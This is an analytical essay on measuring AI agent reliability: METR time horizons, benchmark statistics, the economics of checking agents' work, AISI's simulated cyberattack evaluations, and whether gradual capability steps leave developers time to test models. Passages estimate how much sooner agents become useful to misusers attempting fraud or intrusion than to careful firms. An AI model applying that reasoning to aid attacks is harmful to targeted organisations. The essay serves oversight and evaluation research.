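The length of a benchmark's tasks affects how clearly its score shows a gain. In the table, each model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Per-step success rate | Score on single steps | Score on 50-step tasks | 50% step horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 95% | 8% | 13.5 |
| 97.5% | 97.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 98.75% | 98.75% | 53% | 55 |
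| 99.4% | 99.4% | 73% | 111 |
| 99.7% | 99.7% | 86% | 221 |

The single-step scores flatten while the horizon keeps doubling, as in the calculation by Sinha and colleagues. On 50-step tasks, the first model scores close to zero, then scores rise very quickly over the next few models and more slowly over the last ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain why some abilities seemed to be missing from small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. They pointed out that the tests often gave credit only when every token of a multi-token answer was right, so the score behaved like p^n. On arithmetic problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models jumped at the largest sizes, but the same models improved gradually when the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to change to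 correct each answer. They also found that more than 92% of the abrupt gains reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

The result is good evidence that a score can jump without a jump in the underlying skill. Such jumps can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum gets little from an answer with one wrong digit, and an agent that finishes 53% of its jobs is far more useful than one that finishes 8%. The paper also does not establish that every sudden gain comes from the scoring.

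### How many test items it takes

Suppose an analyst wants to tell a model that gets 99% of its steps right from one that gets 99.5% right. The second model can complete tasks twice as long. The number of independent steps needed from each model is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring two equal models different to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 99% from 99.5% then takes about 4,700 steps per model, on which the models would make roughly 47 and 23 errors. On a 500-step test, one would make about five errors and the other two or three, a gap that often arises by chance. Going from 99.9% to 99.95% also doubles the horizon, but detecting that gain takes about 47,000 steps per model.

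A benchmark with longer tasks needs fewer graded results to tell the two models apart. On tasks of 100 steps, the models would score 37% and 61%, and about 65 tasks per model are enough. Each model still has to carry out about 6,500 steps, so longer tasks reduce only the number of results to grade.

Real test items are less informative than this because they aren't independent. A model's repeated runs on one of METR's tasks usually all end the same way, so running one task eight times adds much less information than running eight different tasks. But giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard task lowers both scores.

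### Flawed and saturated tests

Some benchmark tasks mark correct solutions as wrong. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software repairs, and found flawed tasks that keep the highest possible score below 100%. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks reject correct solutions. A model that solves 90% of tasks then scores 81%, and one that solves 99% scores 89%. The better model can complete tasks more than ten times as long, but applying the chain formula to the published scores gives a factor of 1.8.

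Flawed tasks can also raise a score. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. In doing so, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring code had errors or an agent could easily pass them without doing the work.

Even a sound test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR found this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The time a person needs for a question predicted well whether the older GPT-4 Turbo would answer it correctly, but predicted poorly for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored much higher. If a model fails short questions as often as long ones, its few remaining errors may be as likely to come from mistakes in the answer key as from the model, and METR concluded that it could not robustly measure such a model's horizon.

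### How firm are METR's horizons?

A time horizon isn't capped at 100%, so in principle it can keep showing gains after a percentage score has flattened. The table gives METR's estimates in minutes, before and after METR enlarged the task suite.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Confidence interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
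| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's measured horizon grew by 55% although the model was the same. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the intervals as so wide that they overlap even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Two models with overlapping intervals may still be distinguishable, because an easy set of tasks raises both horizons together. But METR itself says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

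*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the horizon may add little information beyond plain accuracy. METR's own work partly supports this. The horizons it estimated on its suite from overall success rates alone were usually within 25% of those from its full method. The horizon therefore largely restates accuracy in a different unit, but the unit matters because a fivefold gain can look like only four percentage points when reported as accuracy.

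The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than any single horizon estimate. Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. With the larger task suite, METR put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the recent speed-up comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The choice of benchmark affects the doubling time more than the change of suite did. Using models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

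ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratios between horizons stay the same. The check could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would change the trend.

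In March, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its calculation, a penalty term that had made every fitted curve too flat. The mistake lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models and shortened those of weak ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The values in the table predate it.

At the top of the range, the estimates depend on very few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on five of those, and none is longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. A handful of machine-learning research tasks caused most of that difference. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had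 not trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate. Even so, a few tasks moved the horizon by hours, which helps explain why METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues was partly a response to this ceiling. According to Newsroom America, it found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer tasks raises the ceiling only for work that software can grade.

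### Can one index replace many benchmarks?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rose less than 4%, from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 155.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% time horizon rose from 214 minutes to about 12 hours, or 3.4 times as long. GPT-5's horizon predates the March correction, and Opus 4.6's comes after it. If the correction lowered GPT-5's figure by a full 20%, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 4.2 times as long. If only private tasks counted for Opus 4.6, its horizon would be about twice as long, which still sounds like a much bigger gain than 4%.

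The percentage is meaningless, however, because the index has no natural zero. It uses item response theory, as METR's curve does. The statistical model gives each AI an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and predicts the score as

σ(a · (θ − d))

The fit finds the values that best match the published scores. Fithian and his co-author Nguyen explain that the index has no outside unit like METR's human working time. That lets Epoch combine very different benchmarks, but makes the result harder to interpret. Epoch could add 100 to every value, or double them all, and the index would fit the scores equally well.

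Index points can still be related to error rates, within limits. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, which depends on that benchmark's slope. When scores are high, doubling the odds roughly halves the share of failures. By the chain formula, this makes the horizon 1.97 times as long at a score of 95%, but doubling the odds makes it only 1.7 times as long at 50% and 1.17 times at 1%. A steady rise in points can therefore accompany a steadily doubling horizon on a benchmark the models have nearly mastered, but the same rise lengthens the horizon much less on one they mostly fail. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, one doubling of METR's horizon corresponded to between 2.7 and 5.6 points, but that rate need not hold for other pairs of models.

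Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such comparisons. Calling one model a big leap and another a small increment requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The objection applies to a recent finding, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR reviewed the company's internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If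 later points are also easier or harder to gain than earlier ones, the faster rise in the index does not show that progress became 1.9 times as fast.

One way to test the horizons inferred from the index is to compare them with what agents do at work. Naam does this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of agents. He finds that the inferred horizons greatly overestimate the length of research task an agent can complete. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The overestimate is strong evidence against reading an index score as a length of real work. The slower growth is less certain, because the measured success rate would stay down if researchers gave better agents harder jobs.

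## When is an agent reliable enough to work unsupervised?

Whether a firm should let an agent work alone depends on how much harm a failure does and how much work it takes to catch one, so even a perfectly measured success rate isn't enough to decide. An agent that fails four times in five can be worth using on one job, while one that fails one time in twenty is a liability on another job of the same length.

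### The break-even success rate

Take a job of 20 steps that a person does for 100, in any currency, and that an agent attempts for 5. A reviewer can check the agent's work for 15, and the check catches every failure. When the agent fails, the person does the job after all. The firm then pays 20 every time, plus 100 whenever the agent fails. If q is the agent's chance of finishing the job, using it saves money when

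20 + 100(1 − q) < 100

so q has to be above 20%. With 20 equal steps and no recovery from errors, that takes a per-step success rate of only 92.3%.

Now suppose nobody checks, and a failure that goes unnoticed costs 1,000. The agent saves money when

5 + 1,000(1 − q) < 100

which means a success rate above 90.5%, or 99.5% per step. If a failure costs 10,000, the agent needs 99.05% on the job and 99.95% per step. The table adds a check that catches only four failures in five.

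| Situation | Success needed on the job | Success needed per step | 50% step horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check catches every failure | 20% | 92.3% | 9 |
| Check catches 80%, the rest cost 1,000 each | 71.4% | 98.3% | 41 |
| No check, failure costs 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.5% | 139 |
| No check, failure costs 10,000 | 99.05% | 99.95% | 1,452 |

Every row describes a 20-step job, but the 50% horizon an agent needs ranges from 9 steps to about 1,450. This is why METR cautions that its time horizons don't establish that organisations can delegate every shorter task, as *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes. The data are also weakest for the last row, since estimates of an agent's 99% horizon can differ more than tenfold depending on the curve used.

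Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% cuts the average cost of the checked job from 84 to 38. Without a check, and with failures costing 1,000, the same gain cuts the cost from 646 to 187, which is still nearly twice what the person charges. Raising reliability further, to 99.5%, makes the agent's cost about the same as the person's, so this smaller gain is the one that changes what a firm without a check should do.

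A firm that can check the agent's work must also decide when to stop checking. Dropping the check saves 15 per job, but each failure then costs 1,000 instead of the 100 for having the person do the job. This saves money overall only if fewer than 15 jobs in 900, or 1.7%, fail, so the agent needs a success rate above 98.3% per job, or 99.92% per step, to work unsupervised. Between 92.3% and 99.92% per step, an agent with a reviewer is the cheapest arrangement.

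*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) analyses a more general version of this choice, in which a worker decides both whether to delegate a task and how thoroughly to check the result. More thorough checks take more effort, and the worker redoes the task after finding an error. The best choice can switch abruptly as conditions change, and the paper argues that such switches are typical wherever checking takes effort.

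The example also assumes that the person never fails. If the person spoils 2% of jobs without anyone noticing, at a cost of 10,000 each, the human option costs 300 per job on average. The success rate that the unchecked agent needs then falls from 99.05% to 97.05%. As failures get more expensive, the required rate approaches 98%, the person's own success rate.

### Checks that miss errors

Assuming a perfect check for 15 is optimistic for much real work. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which covers OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of agents, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. In the table, missing one failure in five raises the required success rate from 20% to 71.4%. If each missed failure cost 10,000, the required rate would be 96.2%.

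Checking can also get more expensive as tasks get longer. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts raise the cost of verifying the result. In the 20-step example, a check that costs 95 or more is never worth its cost, however good the agent is. The paper predicts that firms under pressure to automate will deploy agents unchecked rather than slow down, so hidden risks will accumulate.

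That prediction is more plausible when the firm doesn't bear the whole loss. If a failure costs society 10,000 but the firm pays only a tenth of it, the firm will accept an agent that succeeds 90.5% of the time, although the threshold should be 99.05% if all the losses counted. Over 1,000 jobs, the lower threshold allows about 95 failures and the higher one about 10.

Reviewers' time may also be limited however much the firm is willing to pay. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests that a firm should set an agent's autonomy by weighing the value of its output against computing cost, expected losses from failure, and the human attention it uses. A firm can then err by paying an expensive engineer to do repetitive work that is easy to verify, or by letting an agent fill the review queue with work that is hard to verify.

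### Cheap attempts

In the checked example, the person took over after one failure. The firm could instead let the agent retry until its work passes the check. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the average cost is 20/q, so an agent that gets 95% of its steps right would cost 56 per finished job instead of 84. The break-even point is still q = 20%.

Retrying helps most when success is easy to recognize and failure does no harm. An agent with a 10% chance of success has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. If each attempt costs 5 units, all 22 cost 110, but stopping at the first success costs 50 on average. A 10% success rate on a 20-step job requires a success rate of only 89.1% per step.

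Somebody who wants to use an agent for fraud or to break into computer networks may be in this position, because they need only one success and can ignore the damage that failed attempts do to others. A careful firm that would lose 10,000 from an unnoticed failure needs 99.95% reliability per step, which corresponds to a 50% step horizon about 240 times as long as the misuser needs, or roughly eight doublings. If step horizons doubled as fast as METR's time horizons have, every 89 to 207 days depending on the period, agents would become reliable enough for the misuser two to four and a half years before they were reliable enough for the firm.

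That lead could shrink if attempts are not independent, since an agent that lacks a skill will fail the same task every time. If it always succeeds against 10% of targets and never against the others, 22 attempts on one target are no better than one. This protects a particular target better than it protects the public, because a misuser who doesn't care which target they hit can try 22 different ones.

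Failed attempts can also get the misuser caught. If each failure has a one-in-ten chance of ending the campaign, an agent with a 10% success rate has only a 53% chance of succeeding before the campaign ends, even with unlimited attempts. If half of all failures end it, the chance is 18%. Better detection therefore raises the reliability a misuser needs, even if it doesn't make the agent less reliable at each step.

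### A 32-step test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often agents complete long simulated cyberattacks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

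If all 32 steps were equally hard and every error fatal, an overall success rate of 3 in 10 would mean a per-step rate of 96.3%, and 6 in 10 would mean 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the overall success rate and lengthened the 50% step horizon from 18 steps to 43.

Ten attempts are too few to be confident in any of these numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If two equally good models finished nine of 20 runs between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it had improved because no model had finished that simulation before.

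The assumption that all steps are equally hard doesn't fit well either. At 96.3% reliability per step, the unfinished runs should have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The April average of 22 steps over all ten runs implies that the seven unfinished runs completed about 18, so the later steps were probably harder. Some runs may also have failed without a fatal error. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens and found that performance was still rising at the limit, so a larger budget might have turned some failures into successes.

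AISI also points out that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the test did not penalize the models for actions that would set off alarms. The test therefore measured success under conditions close to those of a misuser who faces no consequences for failing.

Two newer OpenAI models soon solved a harder simulation, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

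Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, even a model that succeeded only one time in ten would have a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, for a total of about $3,700. The risk of detection therefore matters much more than the cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation.

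### How firms limit their agents

Firms that deploy agents for ordinary work usually limit how long they run unsupervised. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*. In 47% of deployed systems, the agent ran for fewer than five steps before a person intervened, and in 68% for fewer than ten. These percentages come from the 60 respondents who had a system in production or on trial and answered that question, so they could easily be off by 12 points either way.

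Frequent checks reduce the work an unreliable agent has to repeat. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes a 20-step job 36% of the time, so repeating the whole job until it succeeds takes 56 steps on average. If a person checks after every five steps and has the agent repeat only the stretch that went wrong, the average falls to 26 steps. But the average number of checks rises from 2.8 to 5.2, so this method is worthwhile only if checking a short stretch costs less than checking the whole job. In the example where a check costs 15, the finished job costs 56 with checks only at the end. With checks every five steps, it costs 26 if each check costs a quarter as much, but 84 if each costs the full 15.

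At 99% reliability per step, frequent checks save much less work, cutting the steps the agent needs from 24 to 21. The best interval between checks should therefore lengthen as models improve, and firms that still stop their agents every five steps may be checking more often than they need to.

Besides reliability, Pan's group heard that teams limit their agents because the problems are complex, the agents' plans are unpredictable and extra steps take time. Sixteen of the 20 teams the group interviewed set the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. Another team let its agent read live systems and write bug reports for engineers, but not change anything. A restriction like that limits the harm a failure can do, so the team can use a less reliable agent.

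The teams varied widely in how well they could check their agents' work. Programmers can compile code and run tests, but a team whose agent prepares insurance claims learns of a mistake only later, from a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. By the break-even calculation, agents should take over programming much earlier than insurance claims, even if they are equally good at both.

The survey ran from July to October 2025, so it predates models released in 2026. Respondents came mostly through the researchers' own networks and events, and teams may count steps differently. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how developers approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

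### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers work with newer models and can judge the results well. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes from records of real work, and the company left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. The figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without intervention, since a researcher may step in to save time or change the request.

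By October, agents working alone completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is far below the 90.5% needed for unchecked work in the example but well above the 20% needed for checked work. This helps explain why researchers use agents so heavily even though the agents fail most of the longer tasks. In a survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team.

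In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on an economics blog, Naam looked at the shortest tasks in OpenAI's data. Agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He put their 80% horizon at about 15 minutes for January to July, with July little different from the average. Using the example's costs, these agents would not be reliable enough to go unchecked even on the shortest tasks if a failure costs ten times what the person does.

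In November, Naam used newer data to estimate the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. His estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of this gap probably arises because task length depends on whose working time is measured. If OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, adjusting for METR's 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times would reduce the OpenAI gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

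Agents can keep improving even if their 80% horizon stays near 15 minutes. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would complete a three-hour task only 8% of the time, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks around that length. Many of their failures on short tasks must therefore have causes that depend little on task length, such as a misunderstood request or a missing permission. A model could get much better at long tasks without fixing those failures, and it might still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised even on short ones.

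Long tasks matter more for supervised work. Naam notes that in Anthropic's account of its own research, AI models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of tasks and complete none entirely by themselves. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The guess rests partly on redacted evidence, but if it is roughly right, agents can speed up a company's work a great deal while people still check all of it.

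## Can a step in AI capability still be called small?

Checking an agent's work catches mistakes one job at a time. A developer also has to find out what a new model can do that the previous one couldn't. The usual plan is to advance in small steps and test each new model before building the next.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the reasoning behind this plan. Anthropic writes that it can't foresee which safeguards will suit models far more capable than current ones, so it will measure its models regularly and adjust the safeguards as it goes. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what the developer learned about the last one still applies. Any new failures should be mild enough to survive, and the developer can fix their causes before training a more dangerous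 model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on this reasoning when it uses experience with earlier models as evidence that current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what the developer intended.

The plan also requires time between steps. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes an essay published on 30 November 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The company now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor because it gives people time to study a model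 before it helps build the next, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces his announcement.

Some defenders of gradual progress deny that it guarantees safety, including two critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the discussion of the post *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier objects to the book's claim that no current plan could work, but agrees that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. She denies thinking that people will "definitely be fine" because progress is gradual. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill also denies that all will be well as long as capability trends hold. Small steps offer a chance to learn from each model, but that chance depends on the steps really being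 small.

### Four descriptions of one step

Suppose a new model gets 99% of its steps right, where the previous one got 98%. If each model's error rate is constant and neither can recover from a mistake, there are at least four accurate ways to describe the difference.

| Measure | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on single steps | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Average errors per 100 steps | 2 | 1 | half as many |
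| 50% step horizon | 34 | 69 | twice as long |
| Chance of finishing a 100-step task | 13% | 37% | 23 points, or 2.8 times |

Percentage points are the least useful way to describe the gain in a safety test, because one point of per-step reliability adds far less to the horizon at 50% than near 100%. Halving the errors improves safety if the agent keeps doing the same jobs. But if its users then give it jobs twice as long, just as many jobs will fail as before.

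The success rate on a long task is closest to what people worry about, such as whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, but it depends on which task the tester chooses. The same improvement raises success from 82% to 90% on a 10-step task, and from 0.004% to 0.7% on a 500-step task. A developer who wanted the improvement to look small could report either result. The horizon doubles whichever task the tester chooses, so it is the better measure of how far apart two models are. But to decide whether to release a model, a developer still needs its success rate on the dangerous tasks themselves.

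Small tests can also make the step look bigger than it is. If a tester gives the old model ten attempts at the 100-step task, it has a 24% chance of failing them all, and the tester might conclude that it can't do the task at all. The new model has only a 1% chance of failing all ten, so it would seem to have gained a new ability, though its horizon has only doubled.

### Does anything jump?

Someone who thinks these fears are overblown can reply that the example shows no sudden jump in capability. METR's time horizons have grown fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale going from 34 steps to 69 is one ordinary doubling. The increase seems surprising because progress is being measured in percentage points.

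The arithmetic partly supports this. If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the horizon raises the chance of finishing any given task to its square root. If one model finishes a task 1% of the time, successive models, each with twice the horizon of the last, would finish it 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% of the time. No doubling can add more than 25 percentage points, and that largest gain comes when success goes from 25% to 50%.

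To go from 10% to 90% on a fixed task, the horizon must grow by a factor of

ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9

This is about 4.5 doublings, which would take 13 months at the 89-day doubling time that METR measured for the period since 2024, or 18 months if horizons doubled every four months. METR's review of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, a developer could test half a dozen models or more while success on the task climbed from 10% to 90%, and so would have several chances to see the ability coming.

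But 10% to 90% is a wide range. Going from 10% to 50% takes only 1.7 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. For misuse, the range that matters may be lower, since someone who can retry at little risk may need only a 10% success rate. Going from 1% to 10% takes one doubling, or about three months. A model at 1% would probably fail every time in a test of ten or twenty attempts.

The number of doublings also depends on how the hazard rate changes during a task.

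| Assumption | Doublings from 10% to 50% | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Time from 10% to 90%, at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 21 months |
| Constant hazard | 1.7 | 4.5 | 13 months |
| Hazard rising within the task (Weibull shape 2) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.5 months |

METR's curve averages over easy and hard tasks, so it rises more gradually than the success rate on any one task. For a single dangerous task, the other two rows are more relevant. Zhao's uncertain estimates for the strongest models are close to the last row.

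Error correction increases the effect of each improvement in a model. Suppose the old model gets 98% of steps right and recovers from half its errors, while the new one gets 99% right and recovers from three-quarters. The unrecovered error rate falls from 1% to 0.25%, so the horizon grows fourfold instead of twofold. Success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 78%, although single-step accuracy has risen by only one percentage point. The argument that nothing jumps would still hold if recovery had been improving steadily, because time horizons already include its effects. It would fail if a developer suddenly found a much better way to train recovery, or combined a better model with voting on every step.

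A doubling also affects many tasks at once. If 40 kinds of attack each take 70 steps, the model at 98% finishes each one 24% of the time, and the model at 99% does so 50% of the time. Defenders who could have handled one new threat would have to prepare for 40 together. Real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed, so the 40 would probably not all become feasible in the same month. But if they all depended on one missing skill, a model that learned it could suddenly do most of them.

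The reply's most serious problem is that it relies on growth staying steady beyond 16 hours, where METR calls its own measurements unreliable. The trend for publicly released models may also hide acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that public models alone could fit an otherwise unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. He considers that explanation untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

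METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons also began growing 1.9 times as fast, going from 10% to 90% would take about seven months instead of 13. METR's estimate doesn't cover time horizons, so this only illustrates how much the reply depends on the trend.

### What a usable rule would need

A developer who wants to keep steps small could limit how much the horizon may grow between one thoroughly tested model and the next. With a constant hazard rate, that limit also caps how much success can rise on any single task. If the horizon grows g-fold and the new model finishes a task with probability s, the old model finished it with probability s^g. The gain, s − s^g, is largest when s = g^(−1/(g−1)).

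| Limit on horizon growth | Largest rise on any one task | Time to reach the limit, at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 10 points (32% to 42%) | 34 days |
| 2 times | 25 points (25% to 50%) | 89 days |
| 4 times | 47 points (16% to 63%) | 178 days |

If the hazard rises during a task, as in the shape-2 case, a doubling can add 47 points, so the limit would have to be tighter to give the same protection.

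The developer should measure growth from the last thoroughly tested model, even if it has released others since. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. If each of four releases made the tasks a model can complete 1.3 times as long, together they would make them about 2.9 times as long, though each release would look like a small step from the one before.

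Amodei's waiting period doesn't limit the size of a step. The wait would be the same for a model with ten times its predecessor's horizon as for one with 1.3 times, unless the agency in charge extended it, as his proposal allows. He has also asked for rules that block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, and these would cover a very large step. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such a plan depends entirely on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, and that it favours companies that can afford many lawyers.

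Limits on growth work better if the developer also writes down a forecast before testing. Suppose the current model finishes 30% of a set of 50-step tasks, and the developer expects the next one to have twice the horizon. Its forecast is then a success rate of 55%, the square root of 30%. If the new model finishes 80%, its horizon has grown 5.4 times, and the developer has learned that its method for predicting capability is wrong. A wrong forecast should worry the developer more than a high score it expected, because it will use the same method to decide how big to make the next step.

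The test has to be large enough to expose a wrong forecast. In ten independent attempts, a model with a true success rate of 55% would succeed at least eight times in about 10% of tests. On 50 different tasks, it would reach 80% in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

The tasks also have to be longer than those the model is expected to complete. Doubling the horizon raises success from 90% to 95% on an easy task, which is hard to detect, but from 25% to 50% on a task twice as long as the old horizon. Detecting a rise from 1% to 10%, which might interest a misuser, requires tasks about 6.6 times as long as the old horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the tasks would need to be roughly 32 to 106 hours long, but METR's 228-task suite had none above 30 hours. Timing one skilled person on each of 50 tasks of 106 hours would take 5,300 hours, about twice the human time that went into METR's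 original study.

Testers could use fewer resources by recording how many steps a model completes in failed runs, as AISI did. They could then use these counts to estimate the hazard rate and predict success on a longer task, although the prediction would be too optimistic if the later steps were harder.

### Anthropic's rule for re-testing

Anthropic's policy has contained a rule of this kind since 2023. The first version set a three-month interval between tests and a sixfold buffer in computing power, meant to leave room between a tested model and a dangerous one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

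In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the schedule. It explained in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that testing every three months had pushed its teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. From then until Version 3.0, a model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive it. Version 2.2 defines this as either of the following:

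- an increase of four times or more in Effective Compute on automated tests in risky domains
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods for drawing out a model's abilities

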